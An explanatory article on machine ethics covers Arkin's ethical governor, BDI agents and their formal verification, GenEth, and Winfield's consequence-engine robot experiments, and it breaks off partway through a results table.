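# Robot architectures with ethical rules, and machine ethics in belief-desire-intention agents

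## What an ethical robot architecture is, and what a BDI agent is

An ethical robot architecture is a design for a robot's control software in which one component applies explicit ethical rules before the robot acts. A rule can be as short as "do not harm people". The component checks the robot's options (the actions, tasks or plans it could carry out next) against the rules, then forbids some options, ranks them or adds a better one. This research belongs to machine ethics. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) described the field as an attempt to build moral decision-making into machines, as distinct from the older study of what people do with their computers.

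Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the first practical proposal for an ethical robot architecture in the late 2000s. He proposed an ethical governor, a separate component that checks options before the robot executes them. Alan Winfield's group in Bristol later built robots with a consequence engine, which simulates each option to predict the outcome for the robot and the human. In 2019, Winfield, Michael and colleagues wrote in *Machine Ethics* that they knew of only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots, all in constrained laboratory settings.

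Other researchers, many of them at Liverpool and Manchester, write the ethical reasoning declaratively, as statements and rules that people can read and programs can reason about. They run these rules in a BDI agent, a program that chooses its actions using explicit beliefs (the information it treats as true), desires or goals (the outcomes it tries to bring about) and intentions (what it has committed to doing).

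### Implicit and explicit ethical agents

Almost any machine has ethical effects. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor called a machine with such effects an ethical impact agent, and gave the example of a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has an ethical consideration built into its design, like a cash machine that must pay out the right amount or an aircraft with a device that warns the pilot when the ground is too close. An explicit ethical agent has general principles of conduct, applies them to varied situations and can reasonably resolve conflicts between them. Moor reserved a last category, full ethical agents, for beings with consciousness, intentionality and free will, such as normal adult humans. He recommended explicit agents as the target for robot ethics.

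The line between implicit and explicit ethical agents is not sharp. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allowed that the difference may sometimes be only one of degree. Winfield and colleagues described their five robots as certainly implicit but only "arguably" explicit.

They also answered critics who say that such robots only extend the range of safe behaviour and should be called "safety plus" instead. They give the example of a passer-by who stops a distracted child from walking into a hole in the pavement. The act keeps the child safe, but the intention behind it also makes it moral. They grant that robots have no intentions but say that the designers do. This argument supports the word "ethical", but it applies equally to the cash machine, whose designers also meant well. The difference that matters for engineering is that an explicit agent contains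 a rule in ethical terms and applies it to situations that nobody listed in advance.

Dennis and Slavkovik, in *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong* (2018), held that implicit agents are clearly preferable where they suffice, because engineers can evaluate the moral choices while they build the machine. Explicit agents become necessary when the setting is too unpredictable or too complex for that. Designers therefore use explicit agents where it is hardest to give assurances beforehand, which explains much of the field's interest in proof.

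Where the rules come from is a separate matter. Allen, Smit and Wallach, in *Artificial Morality* (2005), distinguished top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches. In a top-down approach, designers encode an ethical theory or a set of principles in software and use it to rank options. In a bottom-up approach, the machine acquires its standards from examples, by a learning or evolutionary algorithm. A hybrid mixes the two, for instance by learning how good or bad outcomes are and then feeding those values to a fixed ethical theory. (Winfield and colleagues use the first two labels the other way round, which can confuse anyone who reads across this literature.)

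Allen and colleagues saw difficulties with both programming in philosophers' principles and training a machine to behave morally. The principles often recommend incompatible actions or none at all, and some look computationally intractable, since the consequences of an action have no natural end. Training is difficult because it resembles the way children develop morality, which is unreliable even for them.

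Most of the architectures in this field are top-down, and they avoid the intractability by considering only a few rules and options. Verification is one reason for this preference. Dennis and Fisher (2024) write in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* that researchers can draw on a long history of program verification to check top-down systems, but that current methods may not allow formal proofs about purely learned systems. The existing techniques also apply to any explicit rules that a hybrid system learns.

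### The three-layer controller and the place of a governor

Robot controllers vary a good deal, but most fit a three-layer model, according to Bremner, Dennis and colleagues in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019). The top layer generates goals, such as fetching a beer from the fridge. The middle layer breaks a goal into tasks, like moving to the fridge and opening the door. The bottom layer turns tasks into motor actions, such as moving forward or raising an arm.

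An ethical governor is a fourth layer, and its position depends on what its rules cover. A goal such as fetching a beer is too general for a rule about harm, because it does not specify whom the robot will pass on the way. A command to raise an arm by ten degrees is too fine-grained. Bremner and colleagues therefore place their governor between tasks and actions, where it evaluates the proposed tasks and passes the most acceptable one down for execution.

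Engineers can verify a separate layer independently of the rest of the controller. But Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues, whose work Dennis and Slavkovik survey, believe that ethical reasoning has to happen at the level of the robot's operating system. Their example is a robot that guards a prisoner of war and has one module for self-defence and another for managing detainees. When the prisoner attacks, the modules can conflict. They want the underlying architecture to predict and prevent that conflict, whereas a governor at the controller's exit receives only the resulting proposal.

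A governor that can only veto also can't help when a person is walking towards a hazard and the controller proposes nothing relevant. A proactive system can start an action of its own to prevent the harm. One way to build such a system is to have the controller propose every possible task. This worked in an earlier experiment that divided the floor into a grid and treated each square as an option, but elsewhere the number of options soon becomes unmanageable. Changing the controller also loses the benefit of a layer that can be tested independently. Bremner and colleagues instead let the governor generate extra options, but only when the controller's own proposals fail the ethical principles.

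### From Bratman's intentions to programming languages

The BDI vocabulary comes from philosophy. In the 1980s, Michael Bratman described people as planning agents, who settle on a course of action and then reason about how to carry it out. Someone who has decided to take the morning train stops weighing the train against the car and starts working out when to leave home. An intention therefore involves a commitment that a desire does not. Agiollo and Omicini (2025) also note, in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, that an agent's desires may contradict one another, but the intentions it adopts must be consistent.

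In the 1990s the computer scientists Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff turned these notions into a logic. It combines operators for time with operators for belief, goal and intention, all defined in terms of possible worlds. In this logic, an agent believes a statement when the statement is true in every world the agent considers possible.

Programming languages later implemented a much simplified version of the theory. Rao designed AgentSpeak, which the widely used language Jason implements and extends, and Louise Dennis and colleagues developed Gwendolen with verification in mind. In these languages, an agent stores its beliefs as a collection of facts, which may be incomplete or wrong, and its goals as a second collection. Plans are rules that state when they apply and what to do, and an intention is in practice a plan that the agent has selected and is carrying out. Programmers usually write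 the plans in advance, and the agent chooses among them rather than inventing new ones.

### One agent through its reasoning cycle

Take a hospital robot that carries medicine from the pharmacy to a ward. It starts with two beliefs, one goal and two plans, given here in a notation close to AgentSpeak's:

```
Beliefs:  at(pharmacy), corridor_clear
Goal:     at(ward)
Plan 1:   at(ward) : at(pharmacy), corridor_clear     <- drive(corridor)
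Plan 2:   at(ward) : at(pharmacy), not corridor_clear <- drive(service_passage)
```

Each plan has the goal it serves before the colon, a guard between the colon and the arrow, and the action after the arrow. The guard is a condition on the agent's beliefs.

A BDI agent works by repeating a reasoning cycle. The details differ between programming languages, and the order here follows the Python version that Bremner and colleagues wrote.

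1. The agent perceives and updates its beliefs. The camera no longer reports an empty corridor, because a patient is walking there, so the agent deletes `corridor_clear`. It keeps `at(pharmacy)`.
2. It reviews its goals. It does not believe `at(ward)`, so the goal stands.
3. It looks for an applicable plan. The guard of Plan 1 fails and the guard of Plan 2 succeeds, so Plan 2 becomes the intention.
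4. It executes the plan, and the robot takes the service passage.

Suppose the drive finishes before the next cycle begins. The location sensor then reports the ward, and the agent replaces `at(pharmacy)` with `at(ward)`. When it reviews its goals, it finds this one achieved and removes it. No plan applies any longer, so the robot waits.

Small choices in such a program can change what the robot does. The agent treats a missing belief as false, a convention from logic programming. If the camera fails and sends no data, the agent lacks `corridor_clear` and takes the longer way round. If the programmer had stored the opposite fact, `corridor_occupied`, the same failure would send the robot down the corridor. The order of the rules can also matter. When several rules apply at once, the Python version by Bremner and colleagues runs the first in the list, so a programmer who writes overlapping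 guards has set a priority, perhaps without noticing.

Agiollo and Omicini describe a fuller kind of BDI agent. At each step, a belief revision function reconciles new perceptions with old beliefs, another function generates desires from beliefs and current intentions, and a filter keeps only the desires the agent considers achievable. The hospital robot needs none of these functions because its programmer fixed the goal.

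### Why machine ethicists chose BDI

The cycle leaves a record that people can follow. A log of the run above would show that the agent deleted `corridor_clear`, found the guard of Plan 2 true and drove through the service passage. An investigator could see from this that the agent took the passage because it did not believe the corridor was clear. Bremner and colleagues argue that recording sensor data alone is not enough, because people also need to see how a decision followed from the data. They consider such explanations hard to extract from utility functions and "virtually impossible" to extract from artificial neural networks.

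Moor had reached a similar idea through philosophy. He proposed understanding explicit ethical robots through what Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, which means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. These words are just a convenient way of talking about a word processor, but in a BDI agent they also name data structures, so anyone can check an explanation against the log. The explanation identifies the rule that fired, but it doesn't establish whether the camera data was accurate or the rule was a good one.

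Declarative rules also suit automatic proof. A numerical score for an option's merits can take endlessly many values, while a rule that only determines which of two options is better leaves few cases to check. However, few roboticists know the BDI languages, and connecting a separate decision language to the rest of a robot's software creates new opportunities for error. Bremner and colleagues therefore wrote their version as a Python library.

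BDI remains in use, though the field has largely moved towards machine learning. The October 2025 survey by Agiollo and Omicini covers agents that hand one or more steps of the reasoning cycle to a learned model, and mentions dozens of new frameworks every year. It also discusses the concern that people who build agents on large language models increasingly treat beliefs, goals and intentions as dispensable. Agiollo and Omicini, following Alessandro Ricci and colleagues, call this eliminativism. They think it may be harmless in simple systems with few agents, but that it generally damages the engineering of intelligent systems. The gap between language-model agents and BDI may be smaller than it looks, because many of these agents keep their picture of the world as text. Agiollo and Omicini note that this text maps easily onto a belief base.

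If a learned model supplies an ethical agent's beliefs, the rules stay readable and can still be formally verified, but if it selects the plans, a log of beliefs and guards is no longer enough to explain the choice. Work on robots for dangerous sites still keeps the decisions symbolic. For example, *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) adopts a BDI agent so that engineers can verify the system's decisions.

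### Model checking and the belief operator

Testing runs a program on selected cases. Model checking automatically searches all executions of a program or model to establish whether a logical property always holds. If the property fails, the search finds an execution that breaks it.

The properties are written in temporal logic, which has operators for time. The operator □ ("always") means a statement holds at all future moments, and ◇ ("eventually") means it holds at some future moment. "Nothing bad ever happens" becomes □ ¬bad, where ¬ means "not", and "something good eventually happens" becomes ◇ good.

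Nobody can check □ ¬bad for a robot in a hospital without a model of the hospital, the people in it and the physics of the robot. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, pointed out that such models bury their assumptions where users cannot see them. They proposed to check the agent's decisions instead, with an operator B for what the agent believes. The two properties turn into

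□ B ¬bad  and  ◇ B good

so that the agent always believes that nothing bad is the case, and eventually believes that something good is. The real world drops out of the model. In its place, the checker feeds the agent every combination of perceptions that its program could receive. With *n* yes-or-no perceptions there are 2ⁿ combinations in each cycle, and the search grows quickly.

The tool for this is AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder). It extends Java PathFinder, a model checker that runs Java programs on a modified virtual machine and explores all their possible execution paths. AJPF is one of two parts of the MCAPL (Model-checking Agent Programming Languages) framework. The other is the Agent Infrastructure Layer (AIL), a toolkit for writing interpreters of BDI languages in Java. According to *Model Checking AORTA* (2015), every AIL agent has a belief base, goals, plans, intentions and a reasoning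 cycle, and some also have a base of further rules. A Gwendolen program runs in its AIL interpreter, the interpreter runs on Java PathFinder, and AJPF looks up beliefs and goals in the agent's own data structures. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) explains that AJPF can check the agent and its environment together if the environment is also a Java program.

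Earlier researchers translated AgentSpeak programs into the input language of SPIN, a general model checker, and checked the translation. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024) describes this history. AJPF checks the program that the agent will run, which removes a layer of abstraction that could conceal errors. Dennis and colleagues concede that program model checking is typically much slower than standard model checking. The search runs before deployment, so it does not slow the robot. *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (2017) applied the same tools to a Gwendolen agent that drives a vehicle.

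For the hospital robot, a useful safety property is

□ (the agent chooses drive(corridor) → B corridor_clear)

and it holds, because Plan 1 is the only plan with that action and its guard demands the belief. A natural second property is ◇ B at(ward), the same kind that *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* gives as its example. This one fails at first. Among all combinations of perceptions there is a run in which the location sensor never reports the ward. The engineer has to add an assumption, namely that every drive ends with a report of arrival, and the property follows from it. Dennis and colleagues regard this as a merit of the method, since the assumption now stands in the open where others can dispute it.

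AJPF verifies the agent's choices given its beliefs, but not whether those beliefs are true. If a trolley hides the patient from the camera, the agent believes `corridor_clear` and drives, and the safety property still holds. It also holds if the patient steps out just after the robot has set off. Sensors, braking and obstacle avoidance need to be analysed by other methods.

The proof also doesn't cover the choice of rules. Dennis and Fisher describe a smart-home agent that was supposed to switch on the lights and evacuate people during a fire at night. Its ethical theory forbade using a bad effect to achieve a good one. The designers had classed switching on the lights as slightly bad because it uses electricity, so the agent ruled out the evacuation.

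## Robots that check actions against rules without simulating them

Arkin's ethical governor began as military research. In 2006 he proposed a three-part project to the US Army Research Office, which funded it for three years, according to Communications of the ACM. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes the design and a prototype. The name comes from James Watt's governor, which keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The ethical governor sits between a robot's controller and its actuators and intercepts every proposal to use lethal force. It checks facts about the present situation against a list of rules, without simulating what would happen next.

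In an interview with Weng (2017), *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, Arkin described the system as a proof of concept, not intended for use in the field. He would limit such systems to narrow tasks, like clearing a building, because nobody can yet encode all the laws of war.

### A law of war as a data record

The governor's rules come from the laws of war, which apply to every armed conflict, and from the rules of engagement, which are the orders for a particular operation. The laws of war go into a long-term memory that nobody can change without two-key permission. The rules of engagement go into a short-term memory and change with the mission.

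Arkin and colleagues call each rule a constraint and store it as a record. This one, slightly shortened, protects cultural sites:

```
Type:          prohibition
Origin:        laws of war
Active:        yes
Description:   Cultural property is prohibited from being attacked
Logical form:  TargetDiscriminated AND
               TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark
```

The program evaluates the logical form, and the operator can read the description to see why the governor refused. `TargetDiscriminated` means that the sensors have identified the target with enough certainty.

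The rule's description protects cultural property itself, while its logical form also prohibits attacks on anything near that property, so someone has to decide what counts as near. Much of the legal judgement therefore goes into defining the terms before the governor runs.

### Prohibitions, obligations and permission

An evidence generator turns sensor data, mission data and the controller's proposed action into statements that are true or false. In one simulated run, an uncrewed aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. Both parts of the logical form above were true, so the governor blocked the attack.

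The general test has two parts:

permit ⇔ (every active prohibition is false) and (at least one active obligation is true)

The governor refuses to permit lethal force if any prohibition is true, however many obligations are true. It also refuses if no prohibition and no obligation is true, because lethal force requires at least one true obligation.

An obligation such as "enemy convoys must be engaged" works as a second condition for permission. A true obligation doesn't make the governor open fire, because the governor only evaluates actions the controller has already proposed.

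After a refusal, the prototype aircraft resumes its mission. The governor also reports the violated constraint to the robot's planner and can request a new plan.

### How collateral damage enters

A proposal that passes both parts of the test goes to a collateral damage estimator, which can change the weapon and the point of release.

1. It selects the weapon most likely to destroy the target.
2. For each release position that would achieve this, it checks the prohibitions again. It then estimates casualties and damage to buildings from fixed radii around the point of impact, and keeps the position with the lowest total.
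3. It compares that total with a limit, which depends on the target's military necessity, a number from 1 to 5 that a human assigns. At 1 the governor accepts no collateral damage, at 2 a low amount, at 3 and 4 a medium amount, and at 5 a high amount.
4. If the total is too high, or every position violates a prohibition, it moves to a less effective weapon and searches again. When no weapons are left, the governor refuses.

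The estimator forecasts consequences only by drawing circles on a map, without modeling how people would move or react. Arkin and colleagues stress that the weapon statistics and the table of limits are hypothetical.

In one demonstration, an enemy convoy was between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a stationary taxi. The military necessity was 2, no rule prohibited the attack, and one required engaging convoys. The estimator rejected positions from which a 500-pound bomb would damage the hospital or the apartments. It found a position that spared both buildings but could kill the people in the taxi, and the governor allowed the attack.

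The aircraft also carried missiles. According to the weapon statistics, a missile endangers civilians within 20 feet, compared with 2,000 feet for the bomb, but is much less likely to stop a convoy (20% against 90%). The published algorithm never evaluates the missile in this case because it stops at the first weapon with an acceptable position. An ethicist or a military lawyer might well dispute the choice to minimise harm only for the chosen weapon.

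The demonstration shows that the program follows its specification in cases its designers built. It leaves out the hardest step, telling combatants from civilians. Arkin and colleagues call the robot's ability to do this a major assumption of the research. A separate component, the ethical adaptor, responds when a strike does more damage than estimated. It uses a model of guilt to make further weapon releases less likely, and eventually the robot stops engaging targets.

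### A governor for patients and caregivers

By 2012 Arkin's group was looking beyond war, and Arkin, Ulam and Wagner argued in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* that robots in eldercare and childcare also need moral standards. In 2015, Shim and Arkin adapted the governor for a robot that mediates between people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers, in *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*. The disease can stiffen the face, so caregivers misread what a patient feels, and the relationship suffers. The robot sits in on their sessions and intervenes when someone's dignity is at risk.

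Permission to fire is either on or off, but a robot mediator needs several kinds of response, so Shim and Arkin replaced the constraints with if-then rules that trigger actions. Four rules apply when the patient yells, swears, interrupts or stays silent for too long. A fifth applies when the patient leaves the seat before the session ends, and a sixth when either person is in danger. To detect yelling, the robot measures the patient's average loudness in the first few minutes and reacts when the voice stays above that level by a set margin for a set time. It might turn its head and say, "Let's calm down now."

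An expert in occupational therapy reviewed the rules, wanted safety to come before everything else, and asked for responses that do not blame patients. In 2017, Shim, Arkin and Pettinati published a later test on a humanoid robot, which is described on the project page *Intervening Ethical Governor*. They showed people aged 60 or older videos of simulated interventions and interviewed them about the robot's behaviour. Trials with Parkinson's patients had not yet begun when Arkin spoke to Weng that year.

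The system is meant to protect the dignity of both patient and caregiver, but five of its six rules monitor only the patient. A caregiver's shouting triggers no rule unless the robot classes it as a danger. Parkinson's disease commonly weakens the voice, so a symptom could trigger the rule about silence even when the patient isn't withdrawn.

### GenEth and the eldercare robot

The military governor's rules come from law and the mediator's from clinical manuals, but many everyday choices are not covered by any such text. Arkin's group has since turned to stored cases. *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Arkin and colleagues) draws them from several ethical frameworks because people do not agree on one moral theory. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson had already used cases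 to derive a general principle. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) presents a program that learns such a principle from ethicists' judgements.

GenEth describes an option by a list of integers, one for each duty. A positive number means that the option satisfies the duty, and a negative number means that it violates it. A case compares two options by subtracting the numbers of the worse option from those of the better one, as the ethicist judges them. The principle *p*(a₁, a₂) is true when option a₁ is ethically preferable to a₂, and it has the form

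*p*(a₁, a₂) ⇔ clause 1 or clause 2 or …

where each clause sets lower bounds on the differences, written Δ, between the two options.

The program finds the bounds using inductive logic programming, a method that infers logical rules from positive and negative examples. It starts with bounds so low that every comparison passes. It then raises them until no wrong comparison passes, adding a clause whenever the higher bounds exclude a correct comparison.

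Anderson and Anderson illustrate this with a car that can take control from its driver. The first cases involve three duties: prevent collisions, stay in lane and respect the driver's autonomy, in that order.

- An object lies ahead and the driver moves into a clear lane. Taking control scores (1, −1, −1) and leaving the driver alone scores (1, −1, 1). The ethicist prefers to leave the driver alone, so the difference is (0, 0, 2). GenEth learns the rule Δautonomy ≥ −1.
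- The driver drifts in and out of the lane with nothing ahead. Taking control scores (1, 1, −1) and leaving the driver alone scores (1, −1, 1). This time the ethicist prefers to take control, and the difference is (0, 2, −2). The old rule now gives the wrong answer, so GenEth replaces it with: (Δlane ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1) or Δlane ≥ 1.

If two cases have identical numbers but opposite verdicts, GenEth reports a contradiction. The ethicist must then add a feature that distinguishes the cases or rate the existing features on a finer scale. GenEth derived a principle with five clauses from six cases.

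Anderson and Anderson tested the principles from four domains by putting 28 questions to five ethicists. The ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. One of the five worked on the project and agreed every time. Without that person, the figure is 95 of 112, or about 85%. About 60% of the questions came from the training cases, where the program's answers match the training verdicts by construction. The test is therefore better evidence of agreement among ethicists than of how the program handles new situations.

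The driving principle can contradict itself in new situations. One clause ranks an option higher if it does better on staying in lane (Δlane ≥ 1), and another ranks an option higher if it does better on preventing harm to people (Δharm ≥ 1). If the car can avoid a pedestrian only by leaving its lane, the two clauses rank staying and swerving in opposite orders. None of the six cases set these duties against each other, so GenEth did not have to resolve the conflict. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases are few and expect more cases to refine the principle.

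Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018), in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, applied the method in simulation and on a real robot. In the Andersons' work with a Nao, a small humanoid robot, the robot can charge itself, look for tasks, engage with a patient, remind the patient to take medicine, warn a patient who refuses, or notify an overseer. It scores each option on seven duties, ranks the options with the learned principle and carries out the top one. The principle alone determines the choice, and no separate controller proposes actions first.

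### The Akratic robot

Arkin's prototype combines true-or-false statements with simple connectives. A deontic logic also has operators for what an agent must do, may do and must not do. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a general logicist methodology for engineering ethically correct robots*, proposed that robots should perform only actions that they can prove permissible in a deontic logic chosen by humans. This is stricter than a list of prohibitions, which allows any action nobody thought to prohibit. However, the robot cannot take an action without such a proof, even when the action is harmless or urgent.

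*Akratic robots and the computational logic thereof* (Bringsjord, Naveen Sundar and colleagues, 2014) studies akrasia, the philosophical term for acting against one's own better judgement. Its human example is Jones, who knows he ought not to drink until he passes out and does not want to, but does so anyway among friends. Its robot example is a guard of prisoners of war with two modules that can conflict. The robot knows it ought not to fire on the prisoners and desires to refrain, but decides to fire.

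Bringsjord's group works in a logic called the deontic cognitive event calculus. It combines operators for belief, desire and obligation with a representation of events over time. With B for belief and O for "ought", the guard's state includes

B O ¬fire(prisoner)

together with a decision to fire. Arkin's constraints describe the target and its surroundings, so they have no means of stating this conflict inside the robot. A system that reasons in the calculus can represent both halves and search for a proof that they clash. *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us* sketches where such reasoning would go: a stack of four ethical layers, distinct from the robot's ordinary software, with the most expressive logic in the last layer. The akratic guard is a precise description of a possible fault, and gives no estimate of how often real robots would have it.

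### The clause "through inaction"

Asimov's First Law prohibits a robot from injuring a human being or, through inaction, allowing one to come to harm. Bremner and colleagues base their argument for proactive governors on the clause about inaction.

Suppose the hospital robot with the medicine detects a patient walking towards an open lift shaft. Its controller proposes taking the corridor or the service passage. Neither route injures anyone, so a governor with the rule "do not injure people" approves both. The designers could add the inaction clause as a further prohibition. Both routes would then break the rules, and so would standing still, which is the only action the governor can substitute for a refused one. The governor can determine that every available option is wrong, but it can't make the robot call out to the patient or block the way.

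Arkin's obligations do not solve this, because they only permit actions that the controller has already proposed. Designers can use a deontic logic to express a duty to warn the patient and to prove that the duty applies, but another component still has to turn the duty into an action the robot can choose. The mediator for Parkinson's patients and the eldercare robot do more than veto actions, because both can initiate them. However, they still depend on a list of responses that someone wrote in advance.

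Defenders of the veto can reply that it is simple and that engineers can add it to an existing controller. The only behaviour it adds is stopping, so it cannot introduce a new way to hurt someone as long as stopping is safe. This argument is strong for a weapon, because a wrongly permitted shot may kill a civilian, which is worse than losing a military advantage by wrongly refusing one. It is weaker for a car on a motorway or a robot holding up a patient, where stopping can itself cause injury.

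Designers can also assign rescue to the controller and keep the governor as a fail-safe. The planner would have "keep people safe" among its goals and propose the warning itself, and the governor would only check that the warning harms nobody. This division is reasonable, but it puts the duty to rescue in the more complicated component, which is harder to verify. Arkin's request for a new plan does not ensure a rescue, because it comes only after the governor refuses a proposal, and the governor has no grounds to refuse a harmless one.

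Another defence of limiting a robot to vetoes is that a mistaken veto usually just loses time, whereas a mistaken rescue can block a nurse's way or humiliate a patient who was only speaking loudly. A robot that steps in needs good grounds for believing that harm will follow if it does nothing. People's current positions often aren't enough to show this, since the patient near the lift shaft may be about to turn round. The robot has to predict where the patient will go, with and without its help.

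## A robot that simulates each action before choosing

Roboticists routinely test control software in a simulator, a program that models a robot and its surroundings, before they run it on the real machine. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gave a robot a simulator that it uses while moving to predict the results of its possible actions. This simulator is the core of their consequence engine. Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, recalls that until 2014 he thought ethical robots were impossible. He changed his mind partly because he realised that the technology he needed was already commonplace.

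### Inside the consequence engine

The simulator's internal model has three parts: the world with its physics, the robot and the other actors in it, and an exact copy of the robot's controller.

1. A tracking component measures where the robot and the other actors are and how they are moving. The engine sets the internal model to match.
2. The engine takes one option and simulates the robot carrying it out while the others keep moving.
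3. An evaluator gives each actor a number for the danger it ends up in.
4. The engine repeats steps 2 and 3 for every other option. Winfield calls this the generate-and-test loop.
5. The safety/ethical logic applies its rule to the complete set of scores and passes the result to the controller, which selects an action.

The next cycle starts from new measurements and keeps nothing from the previous one.

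Unlike Arkin's governor, the consequence engine runs beside the controller, and the robot can work normally without it. In *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (Robohub, 2014), Winfield stressed that the engine only rules out actions. If it rules out every option except one, the robot has to take the one that remains. The engine can therefore produce a rescue, provided that the rescue is already among the options.

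The options therefore have to cover the floor fairly densely, and computing time limits how many there can be. Winfield and colleagues used Stage, an open-source simulator that ran about 600 times faster than real time. The engine had half a second per cycle and looked ten seconds ahead:

600 × 0.5 s = 300 s of simulated motion per cycle

300 s ÷ 10 s per option = 30 options

The robot could travel at most one metre in ten seconds. Looking twice as far ahead would have halved the number of options. Thirty options were too few for the whole arena, so the programmers laid a grid of 6 by 5 points over one square metre around the hole and the goal. Each point was a place the robot could move to, and some were inside the hole.

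### The hole example

Winfield and colleagues explain the ethical rule with a smaller case. A robot and a person are near a hole, and the person is walking towards it. The robot has four options. The evaluator scores danger from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), and a low-speed collision scores 4.

| Option | Robot | Human | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Only the human falls |
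| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Low-speed collision, nobody falls |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Only the human falls |

The rule, slightly reworded, is:

```
IF    the human is equally safe whatever the robot does
THEN  output the options that are safe for the robot
ELSE  output the option(s) least unsafe for the human
```

The engine first compares the human's scores, which are 10, 10, 4 and 10. They differ, so the IF condition fails and the ELSE branch applies. Only "ahead right" has the lowest human score, 4, so the robot drives into the person's path. The engine does not use the robot's own scores here, although two other options would have kept the robot perfectly safe. A governor with a simple rule against bumping into people would have removed the only option that prevents the fall.

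If the person is standing well clear of the hole, all the human scores are 0, so the IF condition holds and the robot goes left or stands still. The condition also holds if the person is too far away to reach, because then every human score is 10. The robot then protects itself, since sacrificing itself would not help the person.

The rule ignores how much the scores differ, so the robot would drive into the hole to lower the human's score from 1 to 0. If two options tie for the lowest human score, the rule outputs both, even when one wrecks the robot. The later declarative version in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* breaks such ties in favour of the robot's own safety.

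In his 2025 talk, Winfield described "ahead right" as the option with the lowest combined score. The sums are 10, 20, 8 and 10, so minimising the sum gives the same answer as the if-then rule here, but the two rules can disagree. Suppose the rescue would destroy the robot, with scores of 10 for the robot and 4 for the human. The sum would be 14, compared with 10 for standing still, so a robot that minimised the sum would let the person fall. A robot following the if-then rule would still attempt the rescue.

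### The weighted sum on the real robots

The experiments used e-pucks, small wheeled robots. With thirty options instead of four, Winfield and colleagues needed a formula to score them and chose potential functions. A potential function gives every point on the floor a value, and the robot heads for points with better values. One function drew the robot towards its goal. A second, stronger one switched on only when the simulation predicted that another robot was in danger, and it favoured points near that robot. The engine also penalised options that led into the hole.

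Dennis, Fisher and Winfield describe the result in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* as a weighted sum of four terms. It can be written as

score = *w*₁ · (closeness to goal) − *w*₂ · (danger to robot) − *w*₃ · (danger to humans) + *w*₄ · (closeness to humans in danger)

and the robot took the option with the highest score.

Under the if-then rule, progress towards the goal can never make up for a person's fall, but in a weighted sum it can unless *w*₃ is large enough. If each term runs from 0 to 1, the human always comes first when *w*₃ is greater than the sum of the other three weights. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield report that the e-pucks' weights reproduced the rule's veto, so the robots behaved much as they would have under the rule. But a reader of the program has to work out the priority from the weights, and anyone who adds a fifth term or changes a scale has to check that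 it still holds.

The formula also affects what the experiments can show. Its last term rewards moving towards a person in danger, so the designers built in part of the solution. Winfield and colleagues say this term was not strictly necessary but made the robot react much faster. They set no penalty for getting close to other robots because infrared sensors already prevented collisions. The e-pucks therefore never had to weigh a collision against a fall, the trade-off that makes the hole example ethically interesting.

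### Experiments with one person in danger

The arena measured 220 by 180 cm and contained a virtual hole 60 cm square. The ethical robot was called A, after Asimov. A second e-puck, H, played the part of a human. H drove straight ahead, turned away from obstacles and had no information about the hole.

Robot A relied heavily on outside help. A motion-tracking system supplied the positions of both robots, and Stage ran on a laptop because the e-puck's computer was too weak. The programmers had entered the hole in the simulation beforehand, so A could not have responded to a new one. In Elektor's *Professor Alan Winfield*, Winfield named accurate sensing as one of the hard problems that remain before anyone can build a practical ethical robot.

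In the first trial, A was alone, and the direct route to its goal led through the hole. A went round the hole every time. In the second trial, H drove towards the hole. In a typical run, A set off for its goal, and after about four seconds its engine predicted that H would fall. A turned and crossed H's path at 5.6 seconds. H's obstacle avoidance steered it away from the hole, and A reached its own goal at 14.8 seconds.

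Robot A saved H in every run of the second trial, but Winfield and colleagues do not give the number of runs. The result also depends on H always turning away from an obstacle. A distracted person might step round the robot and carry on into the hole.

The engine predicted that H would continue in a straight line at the same speed. H deviated slightly, but the engine made a new prediction from fresh measurements every half second, and its errors shrank as A came closer. This method works less well when the other party is also making predictions. *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (Winfield, 2018) describes a test in which two robots with consequence engines approached each other, each predicting that the other would go straight. They passed smoothly in four of five runs. In the other, both turned into each other's path and had to sidestep, as pedestrians sometimes do.

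There is better-controlled evidence that the predictions help with ordinary safety. In a later experiment, a robot had to travel along a corridor past five others moving at random. Robohub's *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* reports that the average danger ratio, a measure of how often another robot came too close, was about 20% without the engine and zero with it. The robot with the engine travelled slightly further and took slightly longer.

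### Two people in danger

For the third trial, Winfield and colleagues added a second proxy human, H2. Both proxies started at the same distance from the hole and drove towards it. Winfield gives the results of the 33 runs in Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014):

| Proxy humans saved | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 9% |
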